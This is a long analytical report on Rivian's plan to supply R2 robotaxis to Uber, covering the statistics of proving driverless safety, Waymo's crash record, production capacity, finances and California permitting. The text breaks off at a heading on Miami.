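In September 2025, Rivian recalled about 24,000 of its 2025-model pickups and SUVs because the hands-free system could fail to recognise a vehicle ahead at low speed. A software update fixed the fault. A recall shows that a particular defect reached customers, but it does not measure how safely the current software drives, and a period without recalls does not prove that the software has no defects.

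There seems to be no public report of an R2 robotaxi prototype on the road, with or without a safety driver, though Rivian may be testing privately.

### Why supervised miles are weak evidence

A crash record from supervised driving measures the software and the human together. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver didn't step in, and drivers catch 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The cars will crash once every million miles, which makes the software look 100 times safer than it would be without drivers.

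Drivers also choose when to use the system, and may switch it off in heavy rain, near a school or at a junction where it once frightened them. A million supervised miles can therefore include very few in conditions that would be difficult for a robotaxi. A robotaxi can stay within its operating domain, but it has to handle whatever happens there.

Developers can learn more from supervised driving by studying each intervention, when the human driver takes over. They replay the scene in a simulator without the human's action and estimate whether the car would have hit anything. In most cases it would not have, but in a few the driver prevented a crash. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the simulator predicts what other road users would have done.

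Supervised miles are still useful for finding faults. They can also show that a system is not ready to drive alone, if the human driver often has to take over, but infrequent takeovers do not prove that it is ready.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Driverless miles avoid this problem, but it takes a great many of them to say anything about rare events. Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is then

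e^(-rN)

A car with a high crash rate could still have a clean record by luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(-rN) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / N, or about 3 / N

If a fleet drives three million miles without an injury crash, its true injury-crash rate could plausibly be as high as about one per million miles.

In the United States, 1.19 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to a federal figure quoted in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026). To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 252 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.19, times 100 million). If one person died, the fleet would need about 399 million miles.

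Less severe crashes happen more often, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Waymo estimated the two human crash rates in this table for the areas where its cars drive. The last column assumes 100 test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.19 per 100 million miles | 252 million | 50 years |
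| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | Nearly 3 years |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 2 months |

The last row makes the task look easier than it is. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, far fewer than human drivers, but a fleet with that rate would still have a 41% chance of at least one such crash in 0.8 million miles. A sensible test has to allow for some crashes, which means it needs more miles.

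The formula also assumes a constant crash rate, but developers keep changing their software. If an update introduces a new fault, the miles driven before it are weak evidence of the car's current safety. Miles driven in dry Phoenix also can't establish how a car will behave in a Miami downpour.

Rivian cannot prove before launch that its robotaxi kills fewer people than human drivers do. No developer could have done so, because only a large service drives enough miles. The planned 10,000 cars would drive 252 million miles in about six months at the same yearly mileage, but they would already be carrying the public. The decision to launch has to rest on the safety case that Rivian must prepare under the contract, with evidence from simulation, test tracks, supervised driving and a limited number of driverless miles. After launch, crash statistics can confirm or contradict it.

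### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the best-documented record of driving without a human. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

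Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage from the same counties, excluding motorways. Because people crash more per mile in busy districts, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

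The second adjustment depends on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, which would only reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

IIHS reached a similar result on injuries with a different method. Its researchers read crash reports from several robotaxi companies and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). These were 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is 68% fewer crashes overall,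 and the reduction for injury crashes was 81%.

The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS and Waymo results are compatible because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, is among the best-known critics of such comparisons. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, covers several objections. The studies pool many versions of the software, and they may use weak human baselines, such as data from the pandemic years. Robotaxis drive some miles empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. A car that stops abruptly can also endanger others.

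Waymo has a good answer to the concern about empty cars, because it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on whether the Waymo has passengers, are also down by 82%. Waymo's reason for pooling software versions is weaker. Splitting the data would indeed leave too few crashes to analyse, but pooling could hide a serious fault in the newest version among years of good results.

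The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but it can't show whether Waymo drives better than an attentive, sober person. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to compare its crash rate with that of attentive, sober drivers.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo has passed 252 million miles, but that distance is enough to tell only if no one has died, and the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates.

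None of this evidence applies to Rivian, whose sensors, software and operations are different. Waymo has shown that a robotaxi can be much safer than the average driver, which was still in doubt a few years ago, but Rivian will have to show that its own car can be. People outside Uber and Rivian may be unable to calculate the R2's crash rate, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but according to IIHS, other companies do not.

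### Whether Rivian can catch up by 2028

Rivian's late start may matter less because a model that learns from recorded driving does not need a new hand-written rule for each situation. Nick Carlevaris-Bianco, a senior director on Rivian's self-driving team, told InsideEVs that nobody had taught the model about speed bumps. It slowed for them because the drivers in its training data had done so. If the model can learn many skills this way, Rivian could achieve in a few years what took Waymo more than ten.

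The same property makes the system harder to validate. Carlevaris-Bianco said that the model has no explicit rule against driving through a red light, so Rivian has to test its response to red lights across many junctions, lighting conditions and kinds of traffic signal. Early versions accelerated too hard on open roads and stopped partway into pedestrian crossings. These faults were easy to spot because they happened often, and Rivian trained them out.

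Rare events are the harder part. If there were 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a mattress falling from a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each occurred once in ten million miles, a car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. For a robotaxi, that is several times a year. But 100 test cars that together drove five million miles in a year would miss about 600 of the 1,000 kinds.

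Rivian's private cars could help most here. If 100,000 of them each drove 12,000 miles a year and shared their footage, they would encounter each kind about 120 times a year. Waymo has no comparable fleet of customer cars. Scaringe said at the December 2025 event that personally owned vehicles account for the vast majority of miles driven in the United States (Fortune, 2025).

After collecting an event, Rivian must still train its software on it and check, partly in simulation, that the new version handles the event without getting worse at something else. Better simulators and larger models may shorten this work considerably, but Rivian has not yet published results showing how much they have shortened it.

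The experience of other developers gives a rough check on both arguments.

| Developer | Starting point | Driverless rides for the public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Project began in 2009 | Phoenix, 2020 | 11 years |
| Motional | Supervised passenger rides in Las Vegas, 2018, under its predecessor Aptiv | Las Vegas, 2026 | 8 years |
| Nuro, with Lucid and Uber | Agreement in 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area, expected in early 2027 | Under 2 years |
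| Rivian | Point-to-Point test with owners, December 2026 | Planned for late 2028 | 2 years |

The starting points for Rivian and Waymo are not equivalent, and the choice slightly favours Rivian's critics. Rivian was already demonstrating its point-to-point software on public roads in December 2025, and counting from then would make its interval three years. Waymo also had to solve problems whose solutions are now widely known, and it needed only two more years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco and another year to reach Los Angeles.

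Nuro's project is the best precedent for a fast schedule, but Nuro has worked on self-driving since 2016 and put an existing system in a new car. Rivian is developing the system and the car together.

Tesla resembles Rivian more closely, since it also trains its software on data from customers' cars and sells supervised driving before offering robotaxi rides. Tesla first gave some customers supervised driving on city streets in October 2020. Almost five years later, in June 2025, it began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, with an employee still riding in each car to monitor it. Tesla started earlier, with older methods, and uses no lidar, so Rivian could reasonably hope to be faster, but it would have to be more than twice as fast to meet its date.

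A late-2028 launch looks possible but unlikely, unless the first service is very small. Rivian could improve its chances by limiting the service to a few well-mapped districts, good weather and low speeds. The contract's definition of an autonomous vehicle would allow these limits, although the redacted milestones might require more.

The last steps before a launch should be visible. Nuro removed the safety driver from its test cars in November 2026. Employees will take the first driverless rides, and the public launch should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). That would put the launch one to four months after the driver's removal. On the same timetable, Rivian would have to remove its safety drivers by about autumn 2028, and would need prototypes with safety drivers on the streets of San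 Francisco and Miami well before that. In four months, 100 cars would cover about 1.7 million miles, which is enough for a first comparison of injury crashes but far too little to compare serious injuries.

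## Building the R2 and paying for it

Even if the software is ready by late 2028, Rivian will need a factory that can build the robotaxis and enough cash to last until they earn money. Cash looks like the bigger problem. Rivian already has capacity for more cars than Uber is likely to order, but in 2026 it has spent about $1 billion more than it took in each quarter.

### Three versions of the R2

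The R2 is a five-seat electric SUV about 4.7 metres long, a close rival to Tesla's Model Y. Rivian started building cars for sale in April 2026 at its factory in Normal, Illinois, and gave the first ones to employees. Customer deliveries began in June (Levin, 2026, *Rivian Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever. Thank The R2*). In early November, buyers could still get only the most expensive version, the Performance (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Rivian Is Doing The Damn Thing*). It costs about $58,000 and has a range of up to 330 miles. Versions from $45,000 should follow in 2027 (Tessier, 2026, *Rivian : 250 M$ d’Uber attendus et un R2 qui décolle*).

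None of these cars is the one Uber wants for its driverless service.

| Version | Driving equipment | Buyers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 on sale now | Cameras and radars, no lidar | Private owners | Since June 2026 |
| R2 with the third-generation platform | Adds lidar and two RAP1 chips | Private owners, and possibly Uber | Customers in 2027 |
| R2 robotaxi | A Level 4 system with undisclosed additions | Uber and its fleet partners | Planned for 2028 |

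In its March 8-K, Rivian describes the robotaxi as a vehicle based on the R2 platform with Level 4 hardware and software. It probably shares its body, battery and motors with the consumer R2, which would keep the cost down. Rivian has to add whatever backup brakes, steering and power the consumer R2 lacks. The cabin also needs changes, because a car with no driver must let the right passenger in and detect a door left open.

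Rivian has not explained where it will install this equipment. If workers add it on the main assembly line, the robotaxis could slow production of ordinary R2s. A separate workshop would avoid that, but its capacity could limit the number of robotaxis. The contract's word for the additions, "Upfits", usually refers to equipment that a manufacturer or specialist adds to a largely finished vehicle.

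### How many cars Rivian can build

Rivian built 19,751 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026 and delivered 19,248, a record. Deliveries rose 58% from the second quarter (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Q3 2026 Deliveries Hit Record 19,248 as R2 Ramps Up*). Rivian does not publish separate figures for the R2, but Kalmowitz reports that it outsold the R1 pickup and SUV combined, as well as the delivery van. If so, the R2 made up more than a third of deliveries, or more than 6,400 vehicles.

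On 29 October, Rivian raised the lower end of its 2026 delivery forecast from 65,000 to 67,000 vehicles (Hansen, 2026, *R2 becomes Rivian's top seller as construction progresses at $5B Georgia plant*). It had delivered roughly 41,800 by the end of September, so it must deliver at least 25,200 more in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast, nearly a third more than it delivered in its record quarter. That is demanding, but plausible because Rivian has just started a second shift for the R2.

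After an expansion for the R2, the Normal factory can make up to 215,000 vehicles a year, including 155,000 R2s. At last quarter's production rate, it would make about 79,000 vehicles a year, or 37% of its total capacity.

Rivian is also building a plant near Social Circle, Georgia, which it announced in 2021, put on hold and later restarted. In its first-quarter results, Rivian (2026) raised the plant's initial capacity from 200,000 to 300,000 vehicles a year and said production would begin in late 2028. The plant will make the R2 and two planned related models, the R3 and R3X. Hansen notes that the expansion depends on whether enough people want the cars.

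The companies have not published a year-by-year delivery schedule for the robotaxis, so the table uses an invented, fairly fast one. Uber takes 2,000 cars in 2028 and 8,000 in 2029. In the larger order, it also takes 20,000 a year in 2030 and 2031.

| Year | Annual capacity for the R2 and related models | Order of 10,000 | Order of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 155,000 | 2,000 (1.3%) | 2,000 (1.3%) |
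| 2029 | 155,000, plus Georgia's early output | 8,000 (at most 5.2%) | 8,000 (at most 5.2%) |
| 2030 | Up to 455,000 | None | 20,000 (4.4%) |
| 2031 | Up to 455,000 | None | 20,000 (4.4%) |

The first 10,000 cars would fit easily into Rivian's factory in Normal, even if the Georgia factory opened late. If Georgia never opened, 20,000 robotaxis a year would take up 13% of Normal's R2 capacity, which would be manageable unless private demand had already filled the factory. Rivian's first-quarter results describe an option to buy up to 40,000 more cars "in 2030". In the hardest case, Uber would buy them all that year while Georgia was not running, and they would take up 26% of Normal's R2 capacity.

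These percentages describe the capacity of the buildings and machines, but a parts shortage could keep production well below it. Claire McDonough, Rivian's chief financial officer, told investors in October that memory chips and commodities were getting more expensive. Each robotaxi will need more computing hardware than today's R2, so a chip shortage could affect the robotaxi more.

For now, though, Rivian's factory is running below capacity. Rivian has to pay for the machines however few cars it builds, so each additional car lowers the machine cost per car. Uber's order would help, but not until 2028.

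### More cars, but similar losses

Rivian has sold more cars in each quarter of 2026, but its losses have barely changed. The second-quarter financial figures below come from subtracting the first and third quarters from the nine-month totals that 雷 reports.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles delivered | 10,365 | About 12,200 | 19,248 |
| Revenue | $1.38 billion | $1.66 billion | $2.16 billion |
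| Gross profit | $119 million | $179 million | $176 million |
| Operating loss | $881 million | About $840 million | $881 million |
| Net loss | $416 million | About $840 million | $907 million |
| Free cash flow | -$1.08 billion | -$0.85 billion | -$1.12 billion |

Rivian's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of making the cars and providing the services) stayed flat in the third quarter even though the company delivered about 7,000 more vehicles. Tessier reports that the cost of each vehicle fell by more than $12,000 from the previous quarter, but the R2 sells for much less than Rivian's older models.

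The first quarter's net loss looks small because it includes a $506 million gain connected with Rivian's spinoff Mind Robotics, not with car sales. Hansen gives the third-quarter net loss as $913 million, which apparently covers only the loss attributable to Rivian's own shareholders.

Software has so far been the more profitable side of the company. In the first quarter, Rivian's car business made a gross loss of $62 million, or about $6,000 per vehicle delivered, while software and services made a gross profit of $181 million. Much of the software growth came from work on vehicle electronics, which Rivian does mainly through its joint venture with Volkswagen. In the third quarter, software and services brought in $605 million, more than 25% of Rivian's revenue.

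### The abandoned profit goal

Before the Uber agreement, Rivian expected to have positive adjusted EBITDA in 2027. This measure of profit leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of long-lived assets, such as factories and patents, over the years a company uses them. Rivian's adjusted version also leaves out certain unusual gains and losses and the cost of paying employees in shares.

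| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net loss | -$416 million |
| Add back net interest | +$15 million |
| Remove a tax benefit | -$2 million |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | +$202 million |
| Add back pay in shares | +$207 million |
| Remove other gains, mostly from Mind Robotics | -$478 million |
| **Adjusted EBITDA** | **-$472 million** |

Adjusted EBITDA is useful for following the car and software businesses without one-off gains. But it leaves out some real costs, including money spent on a new factory and shares given to employees as pay, which dilute the other shareholders. A company can therefore have positive adjusted EBITDA and still be running out of money. In the first nine months of 2026, Rivian's adjusted EBITDA was minus $1.29 billion, while its free cash flow was minus $3.05 billion.

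Rivian dropped the goal on the day it announced the agreement because it expected to spend more on self-driving research. It did not give a new date.

Under accounting rules, the same agreement can bring Rivian money and delay a profit. When Uber buys new shares, Rivian's cash goes up, but the payment does not count as revenue because Rivian is selling shares rather than a product. When Rivian spends that money on engineers and computing, it records the expense immediately. If Rivian took $300 million from Uber and spent all of it on self-driving research in one year, its cash would be unchanged and its adjusted EBITDA would be $300 million lower.

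That is a good explanation for part of the change, but the goal was already ambitious. In April, Rivian forecast adjusted EBITDA of between minus $1.8 billion and minus $2.1 billion for 2026. To break even the next year, it would have had to improve that figure by about $2 billion, mostly through R2 sales. The research plans may have led Rivian to drop a goal it was at some risk of missing anyway.

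Rivian now expects minus $1.75 billion to minus $1.85 billion for 2026, slightly better than its April forecast. But that range implies a fourth-quarter figure of minus $464 million to minus $564 million, which would be worse than the third quarter's.

### Uber's money against the cost of the system

Rivian spent $458 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, $77 million more than a year earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to software and cloud computing for self-driving and to preparations for the R2. It does not report how much of the total goes to self-driving.

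At that rate, Uber's first $300 million would cover all of Rivian's research for about two months, and the full $1.25 billion for about eight.

A fairer comparison with Uber's money uses only the increase in research spending. If that spending stayed $77 million a quarter above its earlier level, the increase would cost $308 million a year, about the same as Uber's first payment. From April 2026 to the end of 2031 it would total nearly $1.8 billion, well above Uber's maximum investment. Some of the $77 million went on preparing the R2, which pushes this estimate up. But nearly all of that quarter came before the Uber agreement, so the estimate leaves out most of the acceleration Rivian announced with the deal, and the real increase could be larger.

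Uber's investment alone is therefore unlikely to pay for Rivian's self-driving programme, and selling the first 10,000 robotaxis would not help much. At the R2's ordinary prices of $45,000 to $58,000, they would bring in $450 million to $580 million, roughly Rivian's vehicle revenue for one month of the third quarter. The robotaxi equipment would raise the price of each car, but also the cost of building it. To recover the cost of the programme, Rivian needs the recurring software fees, the second phase of the order or sales to private owners.

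Private owners may matter most in paying for the research. Rivian would have had to develop better driver assistance for them even without Uber, because Tesla and others already sell it. Every R2 buyer who pays $2,500 for Autonomy+ helps pay for the same research. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people a year bought an R2 and 40% of them chose the package, it would bring in $100 million a year. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole cost of the research to the robotaxi.

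### Where the rest of the money comes from

Volkswagen, a much larger backer than Uber, agreed in 2024 to put up to $5.8 billion into Rivian and their joint venture, also in stages. The latest payment is a useful precedent for Uber's milestones because it also depended on a technical test.

The joint venture tested its new vehicle electronics in winter weather. In this "zonal" design, a few computers each run one area of the car, replacing dozens of small ones that each run one function. Rivian met the testing milestones in March 2026. Volkswagen paid $1 billion on 30 April for 62.9 million shares at $15.90 each, according to the 8-K Rivian filed that day.

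The two investors' contracts set the share price at different times. Volkswagen paid the average price over the 30 trading days before it received the shares, so the market had some time to react to any news of the tests. Uber's averaging period ends before Rivian meets the milestone, which gives Uber a better deal if good test results push up the share price.

Rivian also expected a $1 billion loan from Volkswagen in October 2026. According to 雷, the loan runs for ten years and is non-recourse, so the lender can claim only specified assets if the borrower fails to repay.

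The US Department of Energy has agreed to lend up to $4.5 billion for the Georgia plant. The department first approved up to $6.6 billion, then reduced the loan in April 2026 when Rivian changed the plant's design. Rivian can spend only $4.0 billion of the new total, because the other $494 million is interest that the department will add to the debt. In April, Rivian expected to start drawing on the loan by early 2027 if it met certain conditions. Hansen's report on the third quarter describes construction as under way but gives no new date, and there is no sign that Rivian has drawn on the loan yet.

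Rivian told investors in October that it had $13 billion in available cash and "targeted future capital". The published amounts add up to about that figure.

| Source | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $5.5 billion | In hand at the end of September |
| Unused bank credit | $0.6 billion | Available |
| Volkswagen loan | $1.0 billion | Expected in October 2026 |
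| Federal loan | Up to $4.5 billion | Depends on conditions, for Georgia only |
| Uber's remaining payments | $0.95 billion | Depends on four milestones |
| Volkswagen's last share purchase | $0.46 billion | Depends on production of a Volkswagen with the new electronics |

At the end of September, Rivian had $5.5 billion in hand, less than half of the $13 billion. At the rate it used cash in the first nine months of the year, that money would last until early 2028. The bank credit and the Volkswagen loan would extend that to about the middle of 2028, some months before the planned robotaxi launch.

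Rivian probably won't keep using cash that fast. R2 sales are growing, and the federal loan should pay for much of the Georgia plant. Rivian has also cut its planned 2026 capital spending from about $2 billion to about $1.45 billion, though it may have only delayed some of that spending until 2027. But the calculation explains why Rivian sold more shares in July, and why a few hundred million dollars from Uber is welcome even though it cannot pay for the whole programme. Rivian may well sell more shares before 2028.

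### How investors judged the deal

Rivian's shares rose on 19 March, the day of the announcement, but lost the gain the next day. Investors had to weigh the press release's news of a large customer and up to $1.25 billion against the withdrawal of Rivian's profit goal, which the company disclosed in a single sentence near the end of the 8-K.

The market seems to have treated the agreement as mildly good news at best. The prices Uber and Volkswagen paid for Rivian shares were based on averages, so they give a steadier measure of the reaction than one day's trading. The average that set Uber's first price ended the day before signing, and Volkswagen's average of $15.90 covered the next 30 trading days. If Uber paid about $15.35, the shares were on average less than 4% more expensive after the deal than before it. Other news, including the start of R2 production, also affected the price in those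 weeks.

Morningstar, the investment research firm, raised its valuation of Rivian in response. Such valuations are based on estimates of a company's profits over many years, so they can rise even when profits in the next year or two look worse. A successful robotaxi business would earn most of its money in the 2030s, so a missed goal in 2027 matters little to an investor who expects Rivian to build one.

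The same documents also support a sceptical view. Rivian gave up a goal that investors could check within two years for a business that may not start until late 2028. Most of Uber's money is conditional and dilutes existing shareholders, while Rivian is spending on research without waiting for results. If the software fails, Rivian will have spent the research money and Uber will not have to buy the robotaxis.

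The R2's early success has not settled the debate over whether Rivian will survive. Kalmowitz wrote in November that fears about the company's survival seemed "all but squashed". The sales figures support that view, but it is optimistic given the cash flow. In mid-November, two weeks after Rivian reported its record quarter, its shares were trading 15% below the price Volkswagen had paid in April.

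## Permission to carry passengers in San Francisco, Miami and abroad

A company that is allowed to sell a self-driving car, test it and run it empty may still need separate permission to charge for rides. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and each state decides who or what may drive on its roads. The rules for the R2 would therefore be very different in San Francisco and Miami.

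| Permission | San Francisco | Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the car | Rivian certifies that it meets federal standards | The same |
| Test it with a safety driver | Permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No special permit |
| Run it without a driver | Two further DMV permits, one for testing and one for public service | No special permit, but the car must meet conditions in state law |
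| Charge passengers | Approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | No special permit, but the service must have insurance |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has only some of these permissions. On 30 July 2026, it received federal clearance to put up to 2,500 of its vehicles a year into commercial service. But its San Francisco rides remained free because California had not approved it to charge for them, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

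### Federal rules for the car

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the car does not meet the standards. They mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives.

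Many federal vehicle safety standards were written for cars with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. A car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet these standards with nobody in the driver's seat. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption, and federal law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. If Uber's first 10,000 robotaxis needed the same exemption, deploying them would take four years.

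Rivian and Uber have not announced whether the R2 robotaxi will keep its controls, but removing them would make little sense at first because the ordinary R2 already has them and safety drivers will need them during testing. Rivian would still have to check that the robotaxi equipment does not disable any feature the standards require.

The federal rules may be loosened. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls, and a draft House bill in early 2026 proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. Both changes would help Zoox far more than they would help an R2 with a steering wheel.

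Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the third version of the order, which took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must include less serious robotaxi crashes in a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000.

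### California's three driving permits

California finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The company that makes the self-driving technology applies for the DMV permits, so in this case the applicant would be Rivian. It needs three, in this order:

1. **Testing with a driver.** A person at the wheel watches the road and can take over immediately. This permit covers every public road in the state.
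2. **Driverless testing.** The DMV approves particular areas, hours, speeds and weather. In March 2025, for example, Zoox's San Francisco permit covered a few streets south of Market Street at up to 45 mph.
3. **Deployment.** The company may offer the cars for public use outside a test programme.

A light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages, according to the California DMV summary in Automotive Fleet. Only miles driven under the relevant permit count, which excludes those that private owners drive using Rivian's Level 2 features. Rivian also cannot avoid the first permit by calling a robotaxi prototype Level 2, because the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers any car "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above. The department may use demonstrations and news reports to decide whether a car meets that description.

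Ten test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover the required mileage in about five weeks. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of completing that distance without one, so a test fleet that did the same would provide only weak evidence of safety.

The DMV's decision therefore depends more on the safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover the car's hardware, AI, cybersecurity and daily operation, and the department may ask outside experts to review it. Rivian would also have to report its test mileage, crashes, hard-braking events and any times a car got stuck. This means California will have the mileage figures that the federal crash reports lack.

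Rivian must make some promises that it would rely on Uber to keep. It has to certify that remote staff will answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and that the fleet will receive an order to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. The contract makes Uber responsible for the remote operators.

### Permission to charge for rides

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services and runs separate programmes for self-driving cars with and without a safety driver. Rides in the pilot programmes are free, and companies can collect fares only in the deployment programmes, which require a DMV deployment permit, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

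For a driverless service, the applicant must also have insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan explains, for instance, how a blind passenger will find the right car, how passengers can reach staff during a ride, and what happens if a hostile person approaches the car. The commission decides on a company's first application, and its staff can approve later changes.

Anyone may protest against an application, but only on limited grounds. When Waymo applied to expand in 2026, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, that taxis would lose business and that local governments should have a say. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff rejected the protest because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and the other points were policy arguments. Rivian must tell San Francisco where and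 when the R2s will run, but the city has no veto.

These rules could change before 2028. In August 2025, the CPUC (2025) opened a proceeding that covers partnerships between self-driving operators and other passenger carriers, and Rivian's partnership with Uber fits that description well. A CPUC commissioner issued a proposed decision in the proceeding on 4 September 2026.

### Which permits Rivian and Uber hold

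Neither Uber nor Rivian appears on the California DMV's permit lists of March 2025 or in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*. Both sources are out of date. The DMV listed 30 companies with permission to test with a driver, and a later California State Assembly paper lists 36. Rivian could have been added since, but it does not appear to have announced a permit.

Uber already arranges millions of rides with human drivers in California, but its authority to do so does not extend to robotaxis. The CPUC regulates robotaxis under its rules for charter carriers, the category that includes limousine companies. The contract makes Uber responsible for the ride service's permits, which suggests that Uber would apply to the CPUC. However, Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* that Nuro obtained permits from both state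 agencies for the Lucid project. Rivian and Uber could choose a similar arrangement in their San Francisco Deployment Plan.

Uber could carry passengers in R2s in San Francisco much sooner if a human driver supervised a Level 2 system. Tesla carries paying passengers in California this way under an ordinary charter permit. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, and the same would be true of Uber.

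### Working backwards from the end of 2028

The CPUC's past decisions are the best evidence of how long its approval might take. The dates for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, come from the CPUC's status page, and those for Waymo come from the commission's August 2026 decision.

| Request to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's first paid driverless service | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 7 months |
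| Waymo's first paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Waymo in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Waymo in San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Waymo in more of the state, with a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6½ months |

This would be Rivian and Uber's first application, so the relevant wait is seven or eight months. Even a company with years of paid service can face a long review, as Waymo did most recently. Staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and passengers' safety during major disruptions.

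Cruise and Waymo are the only companies that have completed the whole process. Cruise took 19½ months, receiving its driverless testing permit in October 2020, its deployment permit in September 2021 and permission to charge fares in June 2022. Waymo took almost five years from its driverless testing permit.

Nuro is the most useful precedent for the stage before that. It began testing the Lucid robotaxi with safety drivers in December 2025 and received a driverless testing permit for it in May 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*).

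The table below assumes that the first paid ride is on 31 December 2028. The middle column uses Nuro's pace up to the driverless testing permit and Cruise's after that. The last column allows only three months for driverless testing and three for the DMV's review, both guesses.

| Step | At the pace of Nuro and Cruise | Latest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with safety drivers begins | Mid-December 2026 | End of June 2027 |
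| Driverless testing permit | Mid-May 2027 | End of November 2027 |
| DMV deployment permit | End of April 2028 | End of May 2028 |
| Application to the CPUC | Early June 2028 | Early June 2028 |
| First paid ride | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

On the faster schedule, Rivian would have to start driverless tests about a year before launch. Nuro's timetable would allow it to wait until autumn 2028, but that would leave too little time for California's approvals if they take as long as they did for Cruise.

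Nuro's launch will test this estimate. If it and Uber begin charging passengers by the end of March 2027, Nuro will have gone from a driverless testing permit to paid service in about ten months, half the time Cruise took. At that pace, Rivian could get its driverless testing permit as late as about the end of February 2028. Nuro may have had a head start, though, since it held a deployment permit for slower driving in two counties in March 2025.

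Rivian's hardware schedule leaves little time for delays. Prototypes with lidar could begin permitted testing by June 2027, which would leave Rivian five months to show that the car was ready to drive with no one inside.

A smaller operating domain would make the safety case easier, but Rivian would need an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles to expand it later, then possibly a new CPUC review. When Waymo last expanded, the CPUC's approval came nearly nine months after the DMV's.

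### Why Miami could come first

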